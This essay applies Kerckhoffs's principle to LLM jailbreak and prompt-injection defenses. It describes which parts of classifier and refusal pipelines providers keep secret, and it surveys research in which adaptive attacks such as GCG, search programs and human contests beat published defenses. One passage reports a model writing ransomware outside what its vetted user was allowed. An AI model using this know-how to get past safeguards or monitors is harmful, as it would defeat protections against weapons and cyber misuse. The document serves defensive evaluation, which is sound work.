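# Kerckhoffs's principle and secrecy in jailbreak defenses

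## Kerckhoffs's principle and the parts of a jailbreak defense

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A key is a small secret that users can replace easily, and they can calculate how hard it is to guess. Cryptographers contrast the principle with security through obscurity, which means relying on the secrecy of a system's design to keep attackers out.

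Companies that run large language models face a problem that looks similar. They train a model to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon, and they put further safeguards around it. Some users then look for inputs, called jailbreaks, that get them the help anyway. The companies keep much about their defenses hidden, including the exact instructions the model receives, the filters that check its answers, and the inner workings of the model itself. Cryptographers would distrust a cipher that needed this much hiding. It is less clear whether they should distrust a jailbreak defense for the same reason, because it has different parts from a cipher and fails in different ways.

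### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon assumed about the enemy

According to Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023), Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German at a business school in Paris. In January 1883, he set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is "Il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret, et qu'il puisse sans inconvénient tomber entre ..." (it must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble).

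Kerckhoffs was worried about capture. A few people who exchange letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious trick and change it when they like, but army commanders need one system that serves them all indefinitely, and they carry it into the field. He used "secret" to mean the material part of the system, its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, and expressly excluded the key. If many officers hold that material, any battle in which one of them fights can expose the whole system, even if every officer is loyal. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

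The need to keep the equipment secret also led the French army, in effect, to reserve enciphered correspondence for its commanders in chief, leaving the officers below them without it. Kerckhoffs thought this was reason enough to abandon the code dictionary then in service. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries could copy if they wished.

Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the second requirement often forget this one. The two belong together because an army can safely lose its machine only if it can change the key.

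Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the idea its mathematical form in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* describes a cipher as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ. The sender picks one of them, Tᵢ, with probability pᵢ, and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. The index i is the key. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which means that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, but not the value of i. A family with a single member therefore gives no secrecy, however strange the transformation, because the enemy can apply its inverse. Cryptographers have shortened the assumption to "the enemy knows the system" and call it Shannon's maxim.

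Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system partly to keep the mathematics tractable, and he expected readers to call the assumption unrealistic. He replied that an enemy who is unsure which type of cipher was used can treat the type as part of the key and estimate the probability of each type. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer has to expect that others will eventually find the system out. A cipher can be secure even under this assumption. Shannon proved that it can leave the enemy exactly as uncertain after intercepting a cryptogram as before, provided there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

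The phrase "in the long run" matters for jailbreaks because it leaves open how long a design stays hidden and whether the defender can change it before attackers discover it.

### What the principle leaves open

Kerckhoffs wanted open teaching, but his second requirement does not demand publication. The security technologist Schneier (2002) notes in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that the principle concerns only whether security depends on secrecy, and that a designer who has met it still has to decide whether to publish. His example is the US National Security Agency, which for a long time did not publish its cryptographic designs. On his account, the agency's ciphers did not need secrecy to be secure, but the agency did not want Cold War adversaries to benefit from its expertise. For Schneier, the decision depends on whether there are outside experts who can criticize the design, and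 on who else could use the details.

The principle also allows secrecy as an extra layer. *CWE-656*, the entry on reliance on security through obscurity in MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses, describes a protection mechanism that anyone who learns its algorithms or key data can defeat. The entry accepts obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth", because obscurity makes more work for an attacker, but calls it a significant risk as the primary protection. *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from Purdue University's security research center, CERIAS, adds that an attacker has to probe a hidden system to learn how it works, and the probing can give the attacker away. The post also says that an attacker who works out the hidden design and tells nobody can keep exploiting it until the defender notices.

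A defense relies on obscurity if little of its protection would remain once attackers knew what it hides. If much would remain, secrecy is an added benefit. The components of a jailbreak defense may well differ in this respect.

### One request's path through a layered defense

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker has a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse, applies some transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The attack succeeds if a judge, either a person or another model, decides that the response fulfils the intent of P. The judge does not see T(P), because the transformation may have disguised the intent beyond recognition. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

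Getting one harmful request answered may be worth little to an attacker. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain, and especially on those that leave the model's answers accurate and detailed.

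Suppose a user wants instructions for a chemical weapon and presents the request as fiction. Providers arrange their safeguards differently, but a full set would handle the request roughly as follows.

The provider's software places a system prompt before the user's message, and the model processes both. The system prompt contains instructions from the operator, which the user usually does not see, and some of them may concern safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

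The request also goes to an input classifier. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or probe that reads inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It typically produces a score, and the software acts when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that check inputs and outputs in real time. In a public trial, a handful of people completely beat an earlier version. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another).

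A flagged request need not be refused. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many biology questions to Fable 5 went to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. He found the range of questions affected sometimes comically wide. A cautious threshold catches harmless requests too, and Anthropic openly accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some of them to keep a wider safety margin.

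If the fiction gets past the input classifier, the model itself may still refuse. Developers train this behavior into the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, by fine-tuning the model on examples of how to handle dangerous requests. Xu and colleagues found that such fine-tuning is among the most common defenses in the research literature. It adds little overhead to each answer, but a developer has to repeat the work for every model. Xu and colleagues also list defenses that act while the model is answering, such as steering it toward safer words or stopping a response that has become dangerous.

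An output classifier then checks the answer. This differs from checking the request, because a story that hides the user's purpose may still lead to an answer with recognizable instructions. The attacker can try to disguise the answer too, but the model must then manage to write it in disguised form, and the reader must still be able to use it.

If every real-time check fails and the user gets the instructions, the provider can still find the exchange later in its logs. Anthropic runs stronger classifiers offline for this purpose, and they can outperform the real-time ones because nobody is waiting for a reply. Reviewers can also use batch-level monitoring, looking for attack patterns across many requests or accounts instead of judging each exchange alone. These methods all require stored logs, and Mowshowitz notes that customers have to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5.

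The last part of the defense is account enforcement. The provider can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. It can also loosen the safeguards for customers it has vetted. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public and reserves direct access to Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards, for vetted individuals and organizations. Most of the difference between the two products is therefore outside the model, which also makes it quicker to change. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to close a newly found hole within one to ten days.

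### What a provider can hide

Each of these stages offers the provider several things to keep from the user.

| Stage | What the provider can hide |
|---|---|
| System prompt | That it contains safety instructions; their wording |
| Input classifier | That it exists; its architecture (a language model or a small probe); its training data; the content policy that defines what to block; its weights; its threshold; the score of a given request |
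| Trained refusal | The training examples; the policy behind them; the model's weights; the probabilities the model gives to possible next words |
| Output classifier | Everything listed for the input classifier; whether it checks the answer as the model writes it or only at the end |
| Review of logs | That it takes place; which patterns attract attention; how the monitoring models work and where their thresholds lie |
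| Account enforcement | What counts as a violation; how many lead to a ban; whether an account is under watch; which exchange led to the penalty |

The provider can also keep secret which stage of the defense refused a request. A user who gets a refusal with no explanation may not know whether it came from the input classifier, the model or the output classifier.

A provider can go further and hide that any safeguard acted. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a reader in Hacker News's *System Card* discussion quoted a passage announcing measures that would limit the model's effectiveness on requests for help in developing frontier language models. Unlike the safeguards for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, these measures would "not be visible to the user". The card's list of corrections records that Anthropic later changed this, so that such a request triggers a switch to an Opus model,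 as the other safeguards do. The purpose was to slow rival AI development rather than to stop weapons, but a provider could also silently limit a model's effectiveness when it suspects a jailbreak.

Losing some of the secrets in the table would matter much more than losing others. Anthropic has disclosed that it uses input and output classifiers, which broad subjects they cover, and that it monitors traffic offline. It redacted its published 2025 report to withhold information that could help attackers, among other things. An attacker who knows only that a classifier exists still has to find out what gets past it, but with a copy of its weights they could search for this on a private machine, without sending the provider any requests.

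### What an attacker can see

Researchers sort attacks by the attacker's access. An attacker with black-box access, like an ordinary customer, can send queries and see responses, but cannot see weights, scores or code. Xu and colleagues still allow this attacker to learn from refusals, revise a prompt as often as needed and practice on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the hidden target. Most of the attacks in their survey work under these conditions.

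White-box access means that the attacker can inspect the model's weights and internal computations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. A white-box attacker can calculate how a change in the prompt would alter the response, whereas a black-box attacker has to send the changed prompt and read the response.

Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box access, and the label means little unless a study specifies what the attacker saw. The attacker may have seen a classifier's score for each request, the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, the text of the system prompt, or the architecture without the weights. Xu and colleagues group attacks that exploit exposed scores with attacks that use a model's internals, because both can use informative feedback from every attempt to search efficiently. Even a small change in a score, such as a drop from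 0.93 to 0.88, gives the attacker much more to go on than a plain refusal.

A single label, white-box or black-box, may not fit a whole defense. If a company puts a private classifier in front of a public open-weight model, an attacker has white-box access to the model and black-box access to the classifier. Access also differs from knowledge. A customer who sees only responses may still design an adaptive attack, one made or adjusted for the particular defense, after studying the provider's technical reports. Even white-box attackers in the research literature can know less than Kerckhoffs's enemy would. In Xu and colleagues' survey, they have the model's parameters and architecture but are not assumed to have its training data. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, they would know everything about the defense, including that data, except for a key if it has one.

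### Testing, relying and publishing

Arguments about secrecy in jailbreak defenses often run together three decisions that a provider can take separately.

By Shannon's maxim, a provider testing a defense should give the testers the design, perhaps with the weights and the content policy, and have them use all of it in their attacks. A test in which the testers know nothing measures how the defense holds up against people who have not yet found out how it works.

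It also has to decide what to rely on once the defense is running. A secret may deserve some credit if it slows attackers down or makes them reveal themselves, but it is hard to judge how much credit and for how long. MITRE's warning about using obscurity as the primary protection applies to this decision.

Developers also have to decide what to publish and for whom. Schneier's considerations apply to this decision, and they can favor withholding details even of a defense that would survive full disclosure. Developers can also share details with outside testers and regulators that they don't release to the public.

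Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Testing a classifier against fully informed attackers does not oblige a company to post the classifier's weights online. A good reason to keep a content policy from the public is not necessarily a reason to keep it from the company's own testers.

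## Which secrets in a jailbreak defense can serve as a key

Kerckhoffs advised armies to keep only the key secret and to expect the enemy to learn everything else. To follow this advice, a provider has to know what makes a key a better secret than the rest of the system, and whether any part of a jailbreak defense has the same qualities.

The computer scientist Edward Felten gave two reasons for relying on a secret key rather than a secret algorithm in *Security by Obscurity*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog. People can easily use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does only local damage, whereas an algorithm is hard to vary. A defender who generates keys at random can also calculate how much effort an enemy would need to guess one, but nobody can predict how hard it will be for an enemy to guess which algorithm is in use.

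Felten accepted that some other secrets are reasonable when there is no better option. The military cannot encrypt a troopship, for example, so it has to hide the ship's route. A provider may also have to rely on secrecy for some parts of its defense.

### Felten's tests applied to a jailbreak defense

| Secret | Can the provider replace it cheaply, so that a leak stays local? | Can the provider calculate the effort of guessing it? |
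|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Partly. Retraining can be quick, but many users share one classifier, and old attacks may work on the new one | No, and an attacker does not need to guess them |
| Threshold | Partly. It is one number, but every change affects how many harmless requests the classifier blocks | Yes, but the effort is small, because there are few sensible values |
| Content policy | No. It depends on which requests are dangerous | No. Attackers can infer much of it from public knowledge |
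| Training data | No. The provider would need new examples and a new classifier | No |
| System prompt | Partly. The operator can rewrite it in minutes, but the new text has to give much the same instructions | No. It is ordinary language, not a random string |
| Random choices made at run time | Yes. The software makes new ones for each request | Yes, but an attacker may succeed without guessing them |
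| Credentials of users exempt from the classifiers | Yes. The provider can cancel one and leave the rest alone | Yes, if they are long and random |

The content policy is hard to change after a leak because it has to cover requests that could help someone make a weapon, and those requests stay dangerous. The system prompt is easier to change, but the model has to process it along with the user's message, so users may be able to make the model repeat it.

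It is less clear whether classifier weights can serve as a key. In 2025 Anthropic could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. But a retrained classifier, unlike a new password, has much in common with the one it replaces. It has learned the same task from much the same data, and may well make many of the same mistakes.

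Shumailov, Gao and colleagues measured this overlap in image classifiers in *Sitatapatra* (2019). They trained two copies of a network from different random starting points, altered images to fool the first copy, and showed the same images to the second. One strong attack on a network called ResNet18 cut the first copy's accuracy from 91% to under 1%, and the second copy's from 94% to 15%. Another attack hardly carried over, leaving the second copy at 88%. New weights therefore stop some old attacks, but a provider can't count on them the way an army counts on a new key.

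### Guessing a key and beating a filter

A decryption key separates friend from enemy because the army gives it only to its own officers, and anyone else who intercepts a cryptogram should learn nothing from it. A public chatbot's classifier has to work for strangers, and a chemistry student and a poisoner have the same access to it. Its decision can depend only on what they write, which may not be enough to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from a user who wants to repair the code or one who wants to break into it.

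A classifier also makes errors. It has learned from examples, and it will pass some harmful requests. Keeping the design secret can make those errors harder to find, but it can't remove them.

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tries them one by one will have to try half of them on average. At $0.0005 per try, that would cost about $8.5 × 10³⁴.

Suppose a filter wrongly passes one attempt in 100,000, and attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Here that is 100,000 attempts, which cost about $50 at the same price. Spending $150 buys 300,000 attempts and a 95% chance of success. A filter that wrongly passed a hundredth as many attempts would raise the average cost only to $5,000.

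Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of guessing it and takes the defender almost no effort. Halving a filter's error rate takes better training or a stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish cryptographic hardness from a defense that merely takes an attacker a few days of computing to beat. They would not call a defense truly computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could beat it in 24 hours.

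A real attack could cost more than the $50, which buys only one answer. An attacker who needs dozens may have to pay again for each. In Anthropic's public trial of its earlier classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four managed all eight, and Anthropic estimates that each needed at least 33 hours. The provider may also notice 100,000 suspicious requests and close the account, whereas an enemy can test keys on an intercepted message in private.

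The estimate could also be too high because it assumes that attempts are independent. That is a fair assumption for a good cipher, where a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish just as any other wrong key does, so the attacker learns nothing from a near miss. But an attacker can learn from a prompt that almost gets past a filter. Similarly, a lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, but if a fault makes each dial click at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries.

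Filters usually help attackers less than that lock does, but an attacker can still save an enormous number of guesses. GCG is an automated attack that uses a model's internals to find a string of text that turns a refusal into an answer. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ such strings, so GCG tries only a minute fraction of them, even though Nasr and colleagues consider it slow and expensive.

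### Filters with a secret or random part

Some researchers have accepted Kerckhoffs's principle and tried to give a classifier a key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed an image classifier that contains a secret transformation. The attacker may know the architecture and training data and may see the classifier's output for any image, but does not have the key. Under these assumptions, the defense held up against the best-known attacks of the time.

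Language models have had a similar defense against a different threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that somebody's AI model will follow them. *DataSentinel* (2025) checks incoming text with a second model, which it instructs to repeat a secret string and ignore the text. If the output lacks the string, the software assumes that the second model followed hidden instructions instead, and flags the text. In the published experiments, the string was seven random characters. It passes both of Felten's tests, because even capital letters alone allow about 8 billion such strings, and the defender can draw a new one at any time.

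Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, beat this kind of defense without guessing the string. Their attacker knew how the scheme worked but not the string, had no access to the model's weights and ran no automated search. The defenses caught as few as 1.5% of the attacks, and the main model carried out the attacker's task up to 88% of the time. The second model processes the secret and the attacker's text together, so the attacker can influence what the model does with the secret without knowing it. Nasr and colleagues also got past DataSentinel in every case. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a 100% failure rate under an adaptive attack and calls such methods "particularly fragile".

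Nasr and colleagues also measured how much secrecy helped one defense, MELON. It runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model repeats any action from the first run. An attack that used no knowledge of the defense succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of the paper and code succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy helped but did not stop most attacks.

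Other defenses rely on random choices. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the model's responses by majority vote. This works well against GCG because small changes to its strings often stop them from working. With some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a string's characters cut the attack success rate below 1%.

An attacker can't predict which characters SmoothLLM will change, but often doesn't need to, because a request that misleads the model through its meaning will still work after a few characters change. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an independent audit, tried attacks of this kind on six models and concluded that SmoothLLM's vote reproduced each model's own tendency to refuse or comply. On two of the six, the attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than without it, by up to 14 percentage points.

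*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomness can also help an attacker who repeats a request. If a randomized filter blocks a prompt 95% of the time, someone who sends that prompt 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting it through at least once. A filter without randomness would give the same verdict all 60 times. The paper recommends that designers avoid randomness where they can and also test a version of the defense without it.

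Randomized defenses have produced better results, but in weaker tests. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, describes a scheme that picks one of several language models at random for each request, and reports that it reduced attack success from 37.5% to 0%. An attacker who can resend a prompt may eventually reach the model most vulnerable to it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) includes attacks aimed at its own randomized defense, but they all use the same black-box method.

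A secret of this kind may even leave the defender worse off if an attacker learns it. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) examined a network intrusion detector that processed traffic with a secret random mask. An attacker who could send the detector chosen inputs for a short time recovered the mask, and could then evade the detector more easily than if it had never used a mask.

### What salting can stop

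Many businesses build their chatbots on the same few models, so an attacker can work out a jailbreak once and use it on all of them. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes LLM salting, a countermeasure that the security company Sophos adapted from password storage. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activations that governs whether it refuses. Salting fine-tunes the model so that its refusals no longer line up with that direction, in the hope that jailbreaks designed to exploit it will stop working.

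Vörös tested salting with 300 GCG jailbreaks that always worked on the original models. Salting cut their success rate to 2.75% on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B, two small open-weight models. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 40% to 60% of the jailbreaks still worked after ordinary fine-tuning or a change to the system prompt. The salted models did as well as the originals on a general knowledge test.

A password salt does a narrower job than a key. It is a random value that a system combines with a password before scrambling it, and systems commonly store it next to the result because it need not be secret. *Tight Characterizations for Preprocessing against Cryptographic Salting* (2024) explains that the salt makes precomputed tables useless unless the attacker stores one for every possible salt value. A salt does much less for one person with a weak password, because a thief who has that person's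 salt can try the million most common passwords about as fast as they could without a salt.

LLM salting probably has the same limit. Vörös tested the salted models only against old jailbreaks, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker ran the search again on a salted copy. They also don't show that a jailbreak made for one salted copy would fail on another, which businesses sharing a model would need. The method trains a model away from one known refusal direction, so two salted copies might end up resembling each other. There appears to be no independent test of salting. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls it significantly more effective than fine-tuning, but cites Vörös for the technique.

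The closest evidence comes from other systems, such as image classifiers. Shumailov and colleagues worried that a burglar who can't experiment with the camera in a bank vault might practice on a cheap home camera that uses the same classifier, so they gave each copy of a classifier its own key. On a small network for reading digits, one attack reduced the targeted copy to 0% accuracy, while a copy with a different key still classified 98% of the same images correctly. The key stopped the attacker from reusing the images on another copy, but it did not protect the copy the attacker could experiment with. The keys helped less on ResNet18. An attack that reduced a second copy to 15% accuracy without keys reduced it to about 21% with them, although a detector built into the keyed copy flagged 95.5% of the images.

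*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) tested a secret salt on a semantic cache, which saves computation by reusing a stored answer when a new question is similar enough in meaning to an old one. Attackers can write inputs that the cache wrongly matches to other people's questions. The salt reduced their success only slightly, probably in part because a cache must still match similar questions after salting, whereas a password system can scramble its input completely. A jailbreak classifier has the same constraint because it must give similar verdicts on similar requests, whatever key it contains.

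### Trusted access as a key

Credentials avoid this problem because they don't depend on the meaning of a request. The provider's software checks whether the user holds the right secret, and a nearly correct guess doesn't give an attacker access. By 2025 Anthropic was letting some manually vetted customers use its models without the real-time classifiers' restrictions. It listed the theft of such a customer's API key, the string that identifies an account to the provider's software, as a separate route to a weapon. It also hired outside firms to look for leaked keys and markets where they were traded.

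Such programs spread in 2026. In February OpenAI began a pilot that bases access to stronger cybersecurity capabilities on a user's identity, and in May it extended trusted access to vetted developers working on biological defense (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a restricted model for finding security flaws, began in April with about 50 members and was expanding to roughly 200 (Tomolia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In September Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model only to selected users at first (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

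These programs' rules closely follow Felten's first test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals three tiers of access with reduced safeguards. Customers in the lowest tier who use API keys must replace them at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they will no longer be able to use keys. The higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off and allow at most 75 or 25 approved users, depending on the tier. Administrators can limit access to particular workspaces or roles, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it. Someone who stole a key would have one customer's access for at most seven days, and Anthropic could cut it off without retraining a classifier or changing anything for other customers.

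OpenAI has made its credentials harder to steal as well as to guess. Since September 1, 2026, individual members of its cybersecurity program have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also have to pass a government ID check. Members without the passkey go back to ordinary access.

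A credential identifies its holder but doesn't show what the holder intends to do. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes joining an earlier, single-tier version of Anthropic's program in April. Approval took a few days and explicitly excluded writing ransomware, but the model wrote some anyway. Helton thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This is one person's experience, and the October rules ask for more evidence from applicants who want to do offensive work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that asking members for identification and a professional reason will not prevent all misuse.

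Kerckhoffs's worry about capture applies here too. According to the launch version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic decides who is eligible partly by considering the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel a customer to hand over access. It also retains members' data by default to look for misuse, whereas an army can't monitor officers who have defected.

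Credentials let a provider make the filter stricter for everyone else, because professionals have another way to get access, but they don't correct the filter's errors. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on its general models that block most cybersecurity work, which would be hard to justify if security teams could not apply for an exemption. If a stricter threshold cut the error rate in the earlier example from one attempt in 100,000 to one in a million, the attacker's average cost would rise from $50 to $500.

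## The argument for testing defenses against an informed attacker

Apart from credentials, most of what a provider hides makes a poor key, so Kerckhoffs's principle would have the provider assume that attackers know it. This advice is easiest to follow in testing, because a company can show a design to its own testers and nobody else. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

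1. Details of a defense eventually leak, or attackers work them out.
2. Nobody can measure in advance how long this will take.
3. A defense that only uninformed attackers have tested may look strong because the tests were weak.
4. Developers should therefore measure a defense's strength against attackers who know its design.

The argument holds even if only some details leak. Providers publish some details themselves, staff change jobs, and attackers can learn from a defense's responses. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), for example, used feedback from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to train surrogates of their safeguards. The argument is weaker for details that the provider replaces before anyone discovers them, which is why it exempts keys.

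If a provider knew its design would stay hidden for six months, it could retire the defense after five. A provider could try to estimate this time from past leaks, but its records would include only the leaks it noticed. If an attacker worked out a design and kept quiet, the provider would have no date to record, so its estimate would probably be too long.

Weak tests would be a problem even if designs never leaked. A popular chatbot's users can try far more prompts in a year than a small team of testers can in two weeks. Giving the testers the design partly makes up for this by letting them look where failures are most likely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. Someone who tests a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who searches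 for failures may find one quickly.

### Defenses that only hid their gradients

The longest record of weak tests comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err, often an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers with white-box access usually find one by following the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the classifier's error.

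Some defenses made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the errors it would have led them to. This is like cutting a hillside into flat steps. The valley is still there, but a hiker in thick fog can no longer find it by feeling how the ground slopes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and described three sources of it. A defense may include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. It may make random choices, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or its chain of computation may be so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

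"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks beat six of these completely and succeeded 45% of the time against the seventh. The attackers knew each classifier's architecture and weights and how the defense worked, but not the random choices it would make. The attacks used between 100 and 10,000 search steps.

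One of the seven defenses re-encoded the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined this with adversarial training (training a classifier on adversarial examples) and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. A classifier with adversarial training but no encoding kept 47% accuracy against changes of the same size, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool, although it had appeared to help.

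These developers all followed Kerckhoffs's principle in assuming an attacker with full access, but they ran attacks that made poor use of that access. One team dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues used an attack that cut that team's classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Testers therefore need to know a defense's design and build new attacks around it.

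An attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks work better, something is wrong with the white-box test. The pixel-encoding defense had this warning sign from the start. Its developers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while images made to fool a different classifier lowered it to 67%.

Drawing on this experience, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. The designer may keep a small secret, but has to justify it. The secret must be easy to replace, as in Felten's first test, and attackers must not be able to learn anything about it by sending queries. Fresh random choices can qualify, but a fixed random number that the system adds to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

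They also saw no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and called a defense's success against one an "absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner had themselves included such an attacker in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), alongside attackers with limited and perfect knowledge. They included the unaware attacker only to show that some defenses failed even against it, and later regretted not making that clear.

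### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defenses for language models, two designed against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

Both jailbreak defenses failed almost completely. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. Among the prompt injection defenses, attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, up from a reported 2%. The filter PIGuard did better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model completed only 39% of its legitimate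 tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without any defense.

The attackers had different amounts of information:

| Attacker | What it knew and saw | Effort | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that learned by trial and error | The method section of the defense's paper; the responses; a score for each attempt, partly calculated from the model's word probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case | 98% against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers |
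| Search program | The responses; for filters, also their verdict and confidence score | Up to 800 queries for each case | Above 80% for most pairs of model and defense |
| Human contestants | The model's reasoning and actions, but not whether there was a defense | More than 500 people competing for $20,000 | All 29 cases that the search program also attempted |

The contestants' success complicates the argument for informed testing. They beat all 29 cases without being told about the defenses, while the search program succeeded on 69%. Hundreds of people could try each case, whereas the program had a single run. But the contestants' results still suggest that earlier tests were weak largely because the attackers made too little effort, and only partly because they lacked information.

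Tests with a fixed list of attacks can be so weak that a model with no added defense gets a perfect score. The standard attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI models that use tools, never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added protection. The search program succeeded against the same model in 75% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of any defense. They also warn that a test can't prove a defense robust. The best evidence it can provide for a defense is that testers tried as hard as possible and failed to break it.

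### What developers tested in 2026

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security evaluations of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy.

Some newer tests give the attacker the defense's design. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that browse the web for a user. The attacker controlled a pop-up on a web page and had up to ten rounds to adjust the attack. The attacker also knew the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of defense and browsing method. *DefenseComposer* (2026) includes attackers who know which defenses protect a model and their order. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) used full access to a jailbreak detector's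 thresholds and internals to break it, then tested the replacement it proposed against attackers with the same access.

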